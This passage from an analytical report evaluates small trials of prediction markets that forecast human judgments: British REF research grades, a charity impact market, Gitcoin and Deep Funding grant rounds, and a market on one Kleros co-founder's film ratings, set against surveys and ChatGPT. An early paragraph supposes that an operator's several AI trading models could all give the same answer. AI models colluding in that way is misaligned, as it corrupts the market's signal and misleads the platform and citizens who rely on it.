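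Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and found only sparse, weak evidence that they work. He doesn't yet recommend using them, mainly because people rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. This problem should matter less for AI traders, because an operator could program a model to follow the payment formula. But an operator with several models could also more easily have them all give the same answer.

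Simpler schemes have had more encouraging results. In a trial by Karger and colleagues that Lehmann describes, 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Those the researchers paid for predicting the forecasts of proven experts were significantly more accurate than those with no such incentive. However, the experts' forecasts were a trustworthy target, and a crowd of strangers might not provide one. In another study, people predicted film revenues and earned more for being close to the group's median. They did better than random guessing but were much less accurate than on other questions, which the researchers scored against the real results, although those questions may have been easier.

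### What a few real verdicts add

Suppose the panel rules on 5 percent of cases and the platform settles the rest at the closing estimate. X thinks the panel has an 80 percent chance of restoring a post, but expects the closing estimate to be 50 percent whatever the merits. Its bets then pay on average as if the chance were

0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 50 = 51.5 percent

so X reports 51.5. The few real verdicts hardly change its behaviour.

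Rare verdicts matter more if traders expect one another to reason this way. If they all believe the right estimate is 80 percent and each expects the others to report 51.5, each should report 52.9, and so on. The only stable estimate is 80, so in theory even a tiny chance of a real verdict rules out every arbitrary convention. But each step closes only 5 percent of the remaining gap, so traders would have to reason through 14 steps to get halfway to 80.

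Refunding bets on the unreviewed cases and scaling up payments on the reviewed ones works immediately. X should then report 80 percent whatever it expects other traders to do, so a platform that can afford 50 verdicts should prefer refunds to self-resolution.

If it still settles some bets internally to pay traders sooner, it can check this method by comparing the closing estimates on those 50 cases with the panel's votes. It would stop settling bets internally if the two began to diverge.

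### Markets that never meet an outcome

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think paying traders on a closing price may work better than the beauty contest suggests. They argue that traders who need to guess what others will do have only the question itself in common, so they will answer it at face value. Stock prices also depend on what other people will pay, yet investors usually respond to a company's profits.

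Their first test had only six participants, too few for statistical conclusions, but trading looked similar whether an outside event or the market's own price settled the bets. In a later experiment, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020, *Self-resolving information markets*) found the two kinds of market practically equal in accuracy. But accuracy can be measured only on questions with a known answer, which gives traders something to agree on, whereas people who answer a question of value as asked may disagree.

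*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared three payoff rules that don't use an outside outcome with the usual rule, which does. The three forecast almost as well as the usual rule. Prices and trading volume were also very similar until the last hours of trading, which is also when traders have the most to gain from moving a closing price.

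Companies have used markets like these to learn which products people want, including products that may never exist. In *Securities Trading of Concepts (STOC)*, Dahan, Kim and colleagues (2011) ran eleven such markets on bicycle pumps, laptop bags, cars and video games. Each lasted less than an hour. A trader's final wealth depended on closing prices in eight of the markets and on average prices in the other three.

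Most prices agreed well with surveys, although the markets had a median of only 38 traders and the surveys typically had 100 to 300 respondents. Prices for laptop bags matched purchases in a simulated shop when traders saw simple pictures, but not when they saw the same bags described in a table. All four car markets failed to predict sales over the following six years. Dahan and colleagues explain that the markets measured which cars people liked, not which they could afford.

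Trading may also correct people's habit of assuming that others share their tastes. Dahan, Soukhoroukova and Spann (2011) had 116 business students and 63 employees of a large company trade on smartphone features. In a survey, participants' own preferences biased their guesses about each other's preferences, but market prices largely removed this bias. The prices showed the consensus but not how much people disagreed.

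That consensus is specific to the traders. When two groups of business students traded on the same eight video games, their prices were almost uncorrelated, as were the two groups' own tastes. Dahan and colleagues advise choosing traders who resemble the intended customers or at least understand them. If AI models traded on moderation cases with no panel to settle the bets, the prices would reflect the models' predictions about one another, and the platform would still have to ask citizens whether they agreed.

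## Trials of markets that predict human judgment

Organisers have run several markets to predict human judgments and then collected those judgments. The judges assessed university research, charity projects, open-source software and films. All the trials were small, and in most the traders were people, not AI models.

### Research assessment in British universities

Every few years, panels of academics grade the research of British university departments, and the grades help decide how much government money each department gets. The 2014 round, called the Research Excellence Framework (REF), cost between £60 million and £250 million, depending on the estimate. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, tested whether a market could predict the REF results of 33 chemistry departments. The panels gave each part of a department's submission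 up to four stars, and the researchers averaged these into one score per department.

The team invited researchers from every chemistry department in the country, and 16 took part. They first guessed each department's score in a survey. Each then received £30 worth of points and traded for two weeks in LMSR markets, one per department, with contracts on eight ranges of scores. The median department had four traders and five trades, and two departments had no trades. The team also considered a market on philosophy departments but couldn't recruit anybody to trade in it.

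| Predictor | Correlation with the panels' scores | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey of the same people | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by how well people said they knew each department | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Scores from the previous assessment, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Neither the market nor the survey was clearly better than the other, or than the 2008 scores, which anybody could look up.

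The market came closer to the panels' scores than the survey did. Survey averages ran from 1.7 to 3.8, while the panels' scores for these departments ran from 2.66 to 3.54. But Munafo and colleagues attribute part of the market's advantage to its opening prices. All eight ranges opened at the same price, which implied a score of 2.75 for every department. The weaker departments scored close to that, so the price was fairly accurate even where hardly anybody traded.

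The market's final prices missed the actual scores by 0.24 points on average, whereas the opening price of 2.75 for every department would have missed by 0.39. Nearly all of the remaining error came from predictions that were too low. Two pairs of departments submitted jointly, which left 31 scores, and 27 of these were higher than the market had predicted. Scores had generally risen since 2008, by more than the traders allowed for. The traders predicted how departments would score relative to each other better than they predicted the overall level of the scores.

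The panels' verdicts also depended on which staff each department chose to submit. Departments that submitted a smaller share of their eligible staff tended to score higher than the survey had predicted, with a correlation of −0.68. The panels may have graded the submitted work well, but a forecaster who knew only the quality of the whole department would have got the score wrong.

Munafo and colleagues suggest that a future REF could fully assess a random subset of departments and use a market to help estimate the rest. They don't recommend replacing the assessment with a market, partly because universities would object to funding based on predicted scores. Liverpool, for example, would have had good reason to object, because the panels ranked it second of the departments in the market, while the traders had put it in the middle.

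Universities face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide which papers to submit to the REF. Usually, a few senior academics read the candidates and give them mock grades. In *A look at prediction markets*, Thompson, Munafò and Penton-Voak describe three pilots at the University of Bristol in which staff traded on the grades of individual papers. In psychology, the team also trained a machine learning model, whose predictions agreed about equally well with the internal panel's ratings and the market's.

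The project grew to six markets on 170 pieces of research at three universities, with 4 to 31 traders in each market. Thomson reports in *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* that the markets predicted the mock panels' ratings with over 70 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.48. Thomson calls this correlation strong, but it means prices accounted for only about 23 percent of the variation in the ratings. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would be to give every paper the most common grade. The team couldn't get the real REF scores of individual papers, so the trial shows only how well the markets predicted the mock panels' own predictions of those scores.

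The markets also took a lot of time. On average, 13 people spent 1 hour 50 minutes each on a market covering 28 papers, or about 50 minutes of staff time per paper, which is long enough for one person to read it. Some university representatives doubted that the markets were more efficient than their existing panels, especially for departments with hundreds of papers to assess.

AI traders would remove most of that cost, but they might rely on the same kinds of information as the machine learning model, whose inputs included citations, social media attention, and the authors and their universities. A model can therefore predict a panel's rating partly from a paper's reputation. As with model Y and the apologies, its earnings wouldn't show whether it had learned about quality or only about the panel.

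Thomson proposes using a machine learning model to identify the clearly strong and clearly weak papers, then running a market on the rest. A panel would read the papers on which the model and the market disagreed. This could save time, but the panel would miss any mistake that the model and the market shared.

### Charity projects

In 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction site Manifold tested an "impact market", in which investors pay for a charity project in advance and receive shares in the credit for it. If the project does well, a funder buys the shares for what the funder thinks the results were worth. Investors are therefore betting on the funder's later judgment. In the trial, investors backed 18 projects related to forecasting. Five judges valued the projects six months later, and the organisers paid the median valuation for each.

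Investors were much more optimistic than the judges. They bought shares at prices that valued the 18 projects at about $45,000 in total, while the judges' median valuations added up to $21,125. Only one project made its investor money at the judges' valuations. The investor had paid $300 for all the shares in a series of workshops at the University of Maryland, and the judges valued them at $7,500. The organisers then decided to pay $10,000 more than the medians for two other projects they liked, so three of the 18 ended in profit.

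The design probably contributed to the high prices. Investors could buy shares in a project but not bet against it, so a sceptic couldn't bring down a price that an enthusiast had set. Some investors may also have been happy to lose money on a good cause. The largest investment, $8,000, went to a project that subsidised markets on Polymarket, and the judges had trouble seeing what it added to the many markets already there.

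The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's plan to set up an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges assigned to all 18 projects combined. The organisers paid the median, which was $1,000. If they had paid the mean, that one judge would have added $10,000 to the price, so the choice of formula mattered far more to Mehta's investors than anything they could have learned about the project.

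Mehta's project was unfinished when the judges valued it, so they had to guess how it would turn out. This meant the investors were predicting the judges' forecast, although impact markets are meant to let funders wait for results. Astral Codex Ten offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later valuation of up to $10,000.

The organisers rated the trial 4 out of 10. They had wanted investors to choose projects that the judges would later value, and they disagreed with many of the choices. But they didn't ask anybody to predict the valuations without investing, so the trial can't show whether a survey or an experienced grantmaker would have done better. One of the organisers was also an investor, a judge and a funder of the same project, which would be a serious problem in a market with more money at stake.

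### Grants for open-source software

Gitcoin runs grant rounds for open-source software, mostly connected with Ethereum. In early 2025, it held a contest to predict how its 23rd round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million among projects. Contestants had 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of donations, and 11 submitted valid entries. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best entry, by David Gasquez, had a typical error of 0.016 and the worst had 0.034, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing.

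These contestants were predicting donations, not a panel's judgment. Their most useful inputs included how many people had contributed to a project and how much each had given in past rounds. A donor's habits are probably easier to predict than a considered judgment of a project's value. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat, and a more demanding test would compare the entries with a forecast that each returning project would get the same share as in the previous round.

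The retrospective suggests that a round's operators could use the winning model's predictions if they suspected somebody had manipulated the donations. This option might discourage manipulation, but it gives the operators two lists to choose from. The retrospective concedes that somebody still has to design a rule to stop them from picking whichever list favours the people they know.

In Deep Funding's trial run in late 2025, human experts made about 700 comparisons among 45 software projects. The organisers used these comparisons to score a contest and settle a market. The contest drew 30 entries, and the organisers divided the money according to the winning model's weights. In the market, traders staked more than $10,000 on their predictions. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the organisers subsidised ten model builders to trade, and that five of them made a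 profit and three made small losses.

The organisers lost roughly $6,000 on liquidity. An automated market maker loses what traders as a group gain, apart from fees, so the loss suggests that trading brought the weights closer to the experts' judgments than they were at the start. The number of winners is weak evidence of accuracy by comparison, because some traders will profit in almost any market. The organisers' progress report doesn't score the final prices by the contest's formula, so readers can't tell from it whether the market was more accurate than the winning model.

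Gasquez, who competed in both, is sceptical of the market. In his notes, he argues that good modellers might stay away because entering early matters more than having a good model. Once somebody else has corrected the obvious mistakes, a modeller who arrives a day later with a better model can profit only from the mistakes that remain. He also asks why the organisers don't divide the money directly according to the jurors' comparisons, which they have to collect anyway.

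### The $350,000 round

In Gitcoin's next round, GG24, the operators used market prices to allocate $350,000. The trial's winning model, which had learned to predict an earlier set of jurors, helped decide which projects could take part and be seen by the new jurors. It picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the operators then removed those that were inactive or described themselves as apps, which left 53. They added 44 projects from the trial and their own Deep Funding software, for a total of 98.

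Three kinds of market divide the money. The first sets each project's share. The second sets the project's originality, which is the fraction of that share it keeps, and the third divides the rest among the software it depends on. For example, a project with a 10 percent share and 80 percent originality would be allotted $35,000, of which it would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000.

A committee of three reads the jurors' comparisons and accepts only those with strong written reasons, so the jurors alone don't decide how these markets settle. One member, Mehta, now helps operate the round, and the other two help with its jury and outreach. Screening may remove careless answers, but it also requires traders to predict which arguments three particular people will find convincing.

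Collecting the comparisons was the hardest part. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg writes that Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation promoted the jury app, but few visitors finished. Most of the data came from personal requests. Nearly all the judgments on how projects should credit their dependencies came from sessions in which Mehta met with maintainers, in person or on a call. These sessions produced the best data, but an operator was present while people made the judgments that would settle the bets.

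Niemerg recommends that every project supply at least one juror before it can receive money. This would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also be rating projects that compete with their own for the same $350,000.

The operators have also had to pay people to trade. They lend trading money to model builders who perform well. The borrowers keep any profit, and if they lose money they return only what is left. Suppose a trader borrows $100 and stakes all of it on a fair coin toss. Half the time she gains $100, and otherwise she loses nothing of her own, so she makes $50 on average without knowing anything. The terms therefore encourage large, risky bets, which a market with about $1,500 in trades can't easily correct.

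GG24 also includes contests for model builders, but such contests can easily stop measuring prediction. In the *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* thread, a contestant called Achankun describes spending three months reducing a model's error on the public leaderboard from 0.43 to 0.26. Under the contest's scoring formula, an error of 0.26 would send about 13 percent of the money to the wrong projects. On June 3, 2026, the organisers released the jurors' weights for 50 of the 98 projects. Achankun copied them, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, and took first place with an error of nearly zero.

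The organisers held back some jury data to use in the final ranking, which should penalise an entry like this. If they had instead adopted the top entry on the public leaderboard, 48 projects would have lost nearly all their funding.

Something similar happened in the contest on dependencies. The public score depended on only three projects, and the organisers released the jurors' weights for those three about a week before the contest closed. A contestant called Ash says in the same thread that more than 50 earlier submissions had got stuck at an error of about 0.27. After the release, Ash built a model from general features, such as how many files use a dependency, and its error was 0.36. Ash then studied its mistakes on the three projects, wrote language-model prompts explaining why those dependencies mattered, and reduced the error to 0.075. The model with an error of 0.36 might well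 be the better predictor for the other 80 projects, since its error hardly changed when Ash fitted it to two of the three projects and tested it on the third.

The operators planned to settle the markets and set the grants at the end of the following round, GG25. The main contest closed on June 19, 2026, while contestants were still waiting for a final ranking. The operators don't appear to have published a settlement by early December 2026.

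### One man's taste in films

In March 2026, Kleros, which runs online juries for settling disputes, opened markets on how its co-founder Clément Lesaege would rate 16 films. This trial follows Buterin's plan for distilled human judgment more closely than any other. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* explains that a rating is a percentile, so a 65 means that Lesaege liked the film more than 65 percent of those he had rated before. A contract on a film pays a cent for each point of its rating. Lesaege's past ratings were public, so traders could study his taste.

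Lesaege would watch only five of the films: the three with the highest prices, one drawn at random and one he chose himself. Traders would neither gain nor lose on the other 11. Over about four weeks, 113 people traded, many of them with $25 in free credit. The table shows the results Kleros published, including predictions from ChatGPT with and without access to Lesaege's history.

| Film | Why he watched it | Market | ChatGPT with his history | ChatGPT without it | His rating |
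|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | High price | 71 | 30 | 90 | 27 |
| Alien | High price | 70 | 55 | 88 | 23 |
| Bacurau | High price | 67 | 55 | 83 | 30 |
| Judge Dredd | Random draw | 54 | 57 | 45 | 37 |
| Demolition Man | His own choice | 61 | 61 | 69 | 76 |

In Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), the market's predictions were off by 32 points on average, and ChatGPT's were off by 19 when it had Clément's history. The paper gives an average error of about 42 for ChatGPT without that history, based on three runs, although the figures in the table average 39. Ratings from the film site Criticker were off by 38.

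Kleros regards the market's lead over Criticker as "a real signal, not noise". But the 6-point lead comes from only five films and has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be luck. Percentiles average about 50 across all the films a person has rated, and guessing 50 for every film would have beaten both the market and Criticker, missing by only 22 points.

The market was no better at ranking the films. It placed each film an average of 2.4 positions from its place in Lesaege's ranking, the largest average possible with five films. Random orderings would average 1.6. Criticker and ChatGPT without his history also averaged 2.4, while ChatGPT with his history averaged 0.6.

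The three films that Lesaege watched because of their high prices were overpriced by 37 to 47 points. Choosing the highest prices tends to select the largest overestimates, as with the 16 drafts of a moderation rule. The rule for choosing films also discouraged traders from correcting these prices. As in the market on rules A and B, a trader who sold *Alien* until it fell out of the top three would probably have made nothing, because Lesaege wouldn't have watched it. The fourth film closed at 61 or higher, so even a trader certain that Lesaege would rate *Alien* 23 had little reason to push its price below about 61.

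Lesaege offers two other explanations. He is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, so a film has to be very good to reach a high percentile. He also tends to watch films he expects to enjoy, and he hadn't chosen most of these. Both are plausible, but a trader could have allowed for them by looking at his public ratings.

Only *Judge Dredd* was chosen at random, so it is the only fair test of how accurate the 16 prices were in general. The market's prediction for it was off by 17 points. One film is very little evidence about the other 15, and choosing all five at random would have made a much better experiment with no extra work for Lesaege.

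Kleros has announced a second round in which Lesaege picks all the candidates himself. That should help with films he would never have chosen to watch, but it won't remove the overpricing if he again watches the highest-priced films. Kleros doesn't appear to have published the second round's results by early December 2026.

### How the markets compared with simpler methods

The table lists each trial's main result next to the best available comparison with a simpler method, such as a survey of the same people or a single well-informed model.

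| Trial | Who judged | Size | Main result | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REF market, 2014 | Expert panels | 16 traders, 33 departments | Correlation of 0.71 | Survey 0.80, 2008 scores 0.84 |
| University pilots | Mock REF panels | 4 to 31 traders per market, 170 papers | Correlation of 0.48 | Machine learning about as good in one market |
| Impact market, 2023 | Five judges | 18 projects | Investors' valuations $45,000, judges' $21,125 | None tested |
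| GG23 contest, 2025 | Donors, not a panel | 11 models | Best error 0.016 | Random guessing about 0.04 |
| Deep Funding trial, 2025 | Expert jurors | 45 projects, over $10,000 traded | Five of ten subsidised traders in profit | Contest with 30 entries, no common score |
| GG24 | Jurors, screened by a committee | 98 projects, $350,000 in grants | No published settlement found | Opening weights from a model |
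| Film market, 2026 | One person | 113 traders, 16 films, 5 judged | Average error of 32 points | Guess of 50: 22 points; ChatGPT with his history: 19 |

Only the REF trial compared a market with a survey of the same people. The market's forecasts were closer to the actual results, partly because of a lucky opening price, but the market wasn't clearly better at telling good departments from bad ones. For a funder who needed only a ranking, the survey would have worked about as well without two weeks of trading.

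Only the film trial has published a direct comparison of a market's errors with a language model's, and the model was more accurate. Its 13-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from *12 Angry Men*. The model also had information that traders couldn't access, because it was Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, with a memory of his preferences. Kleros doesn't say whether he saw its predictions before he rated the films. If he did, they may have influenced him, as AI suggestions influenced people in other studies.

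A good model can complement a market, because people can trade on its predictions. Somebody with access to Lesaege's ChatGPT could have bet against *12 Angry Men* at 29 cents and collected 73 cents. With enough money, that trader would have pushed the price down towards the model's estimate of 30, at least until the film was about to drop out of the top three. The market did badly partly because nobody with that information was trading. An organiser who already has the best-informed model can use its predictions without a market. A market becomes useful when the organiser doesn't know which model is best, or when several people each know something different.

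Deep Funding could provide a better test than any of the finished trials. In GG24, the opening weights came from the model that won the earlier contest. When the operators settle the markets, they can measure how far the opening and closing weights each are from the jurors' final weights. If the closing weights are closer, the traders will have improved on a single good model. The comparison will be imperfect because the jurors saw AI suggestions based on another set of model weights while voting.

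The operators could answer Gasquez's question with the same data. They could randomly split the jurors' comparisons in half, calculate weights directly from the first half, and test whether those weights or the market's prices better predict the second half. If the weights predict it as well as the prices do, the money for liquidity and trading subsidies would be better spent on jurors.
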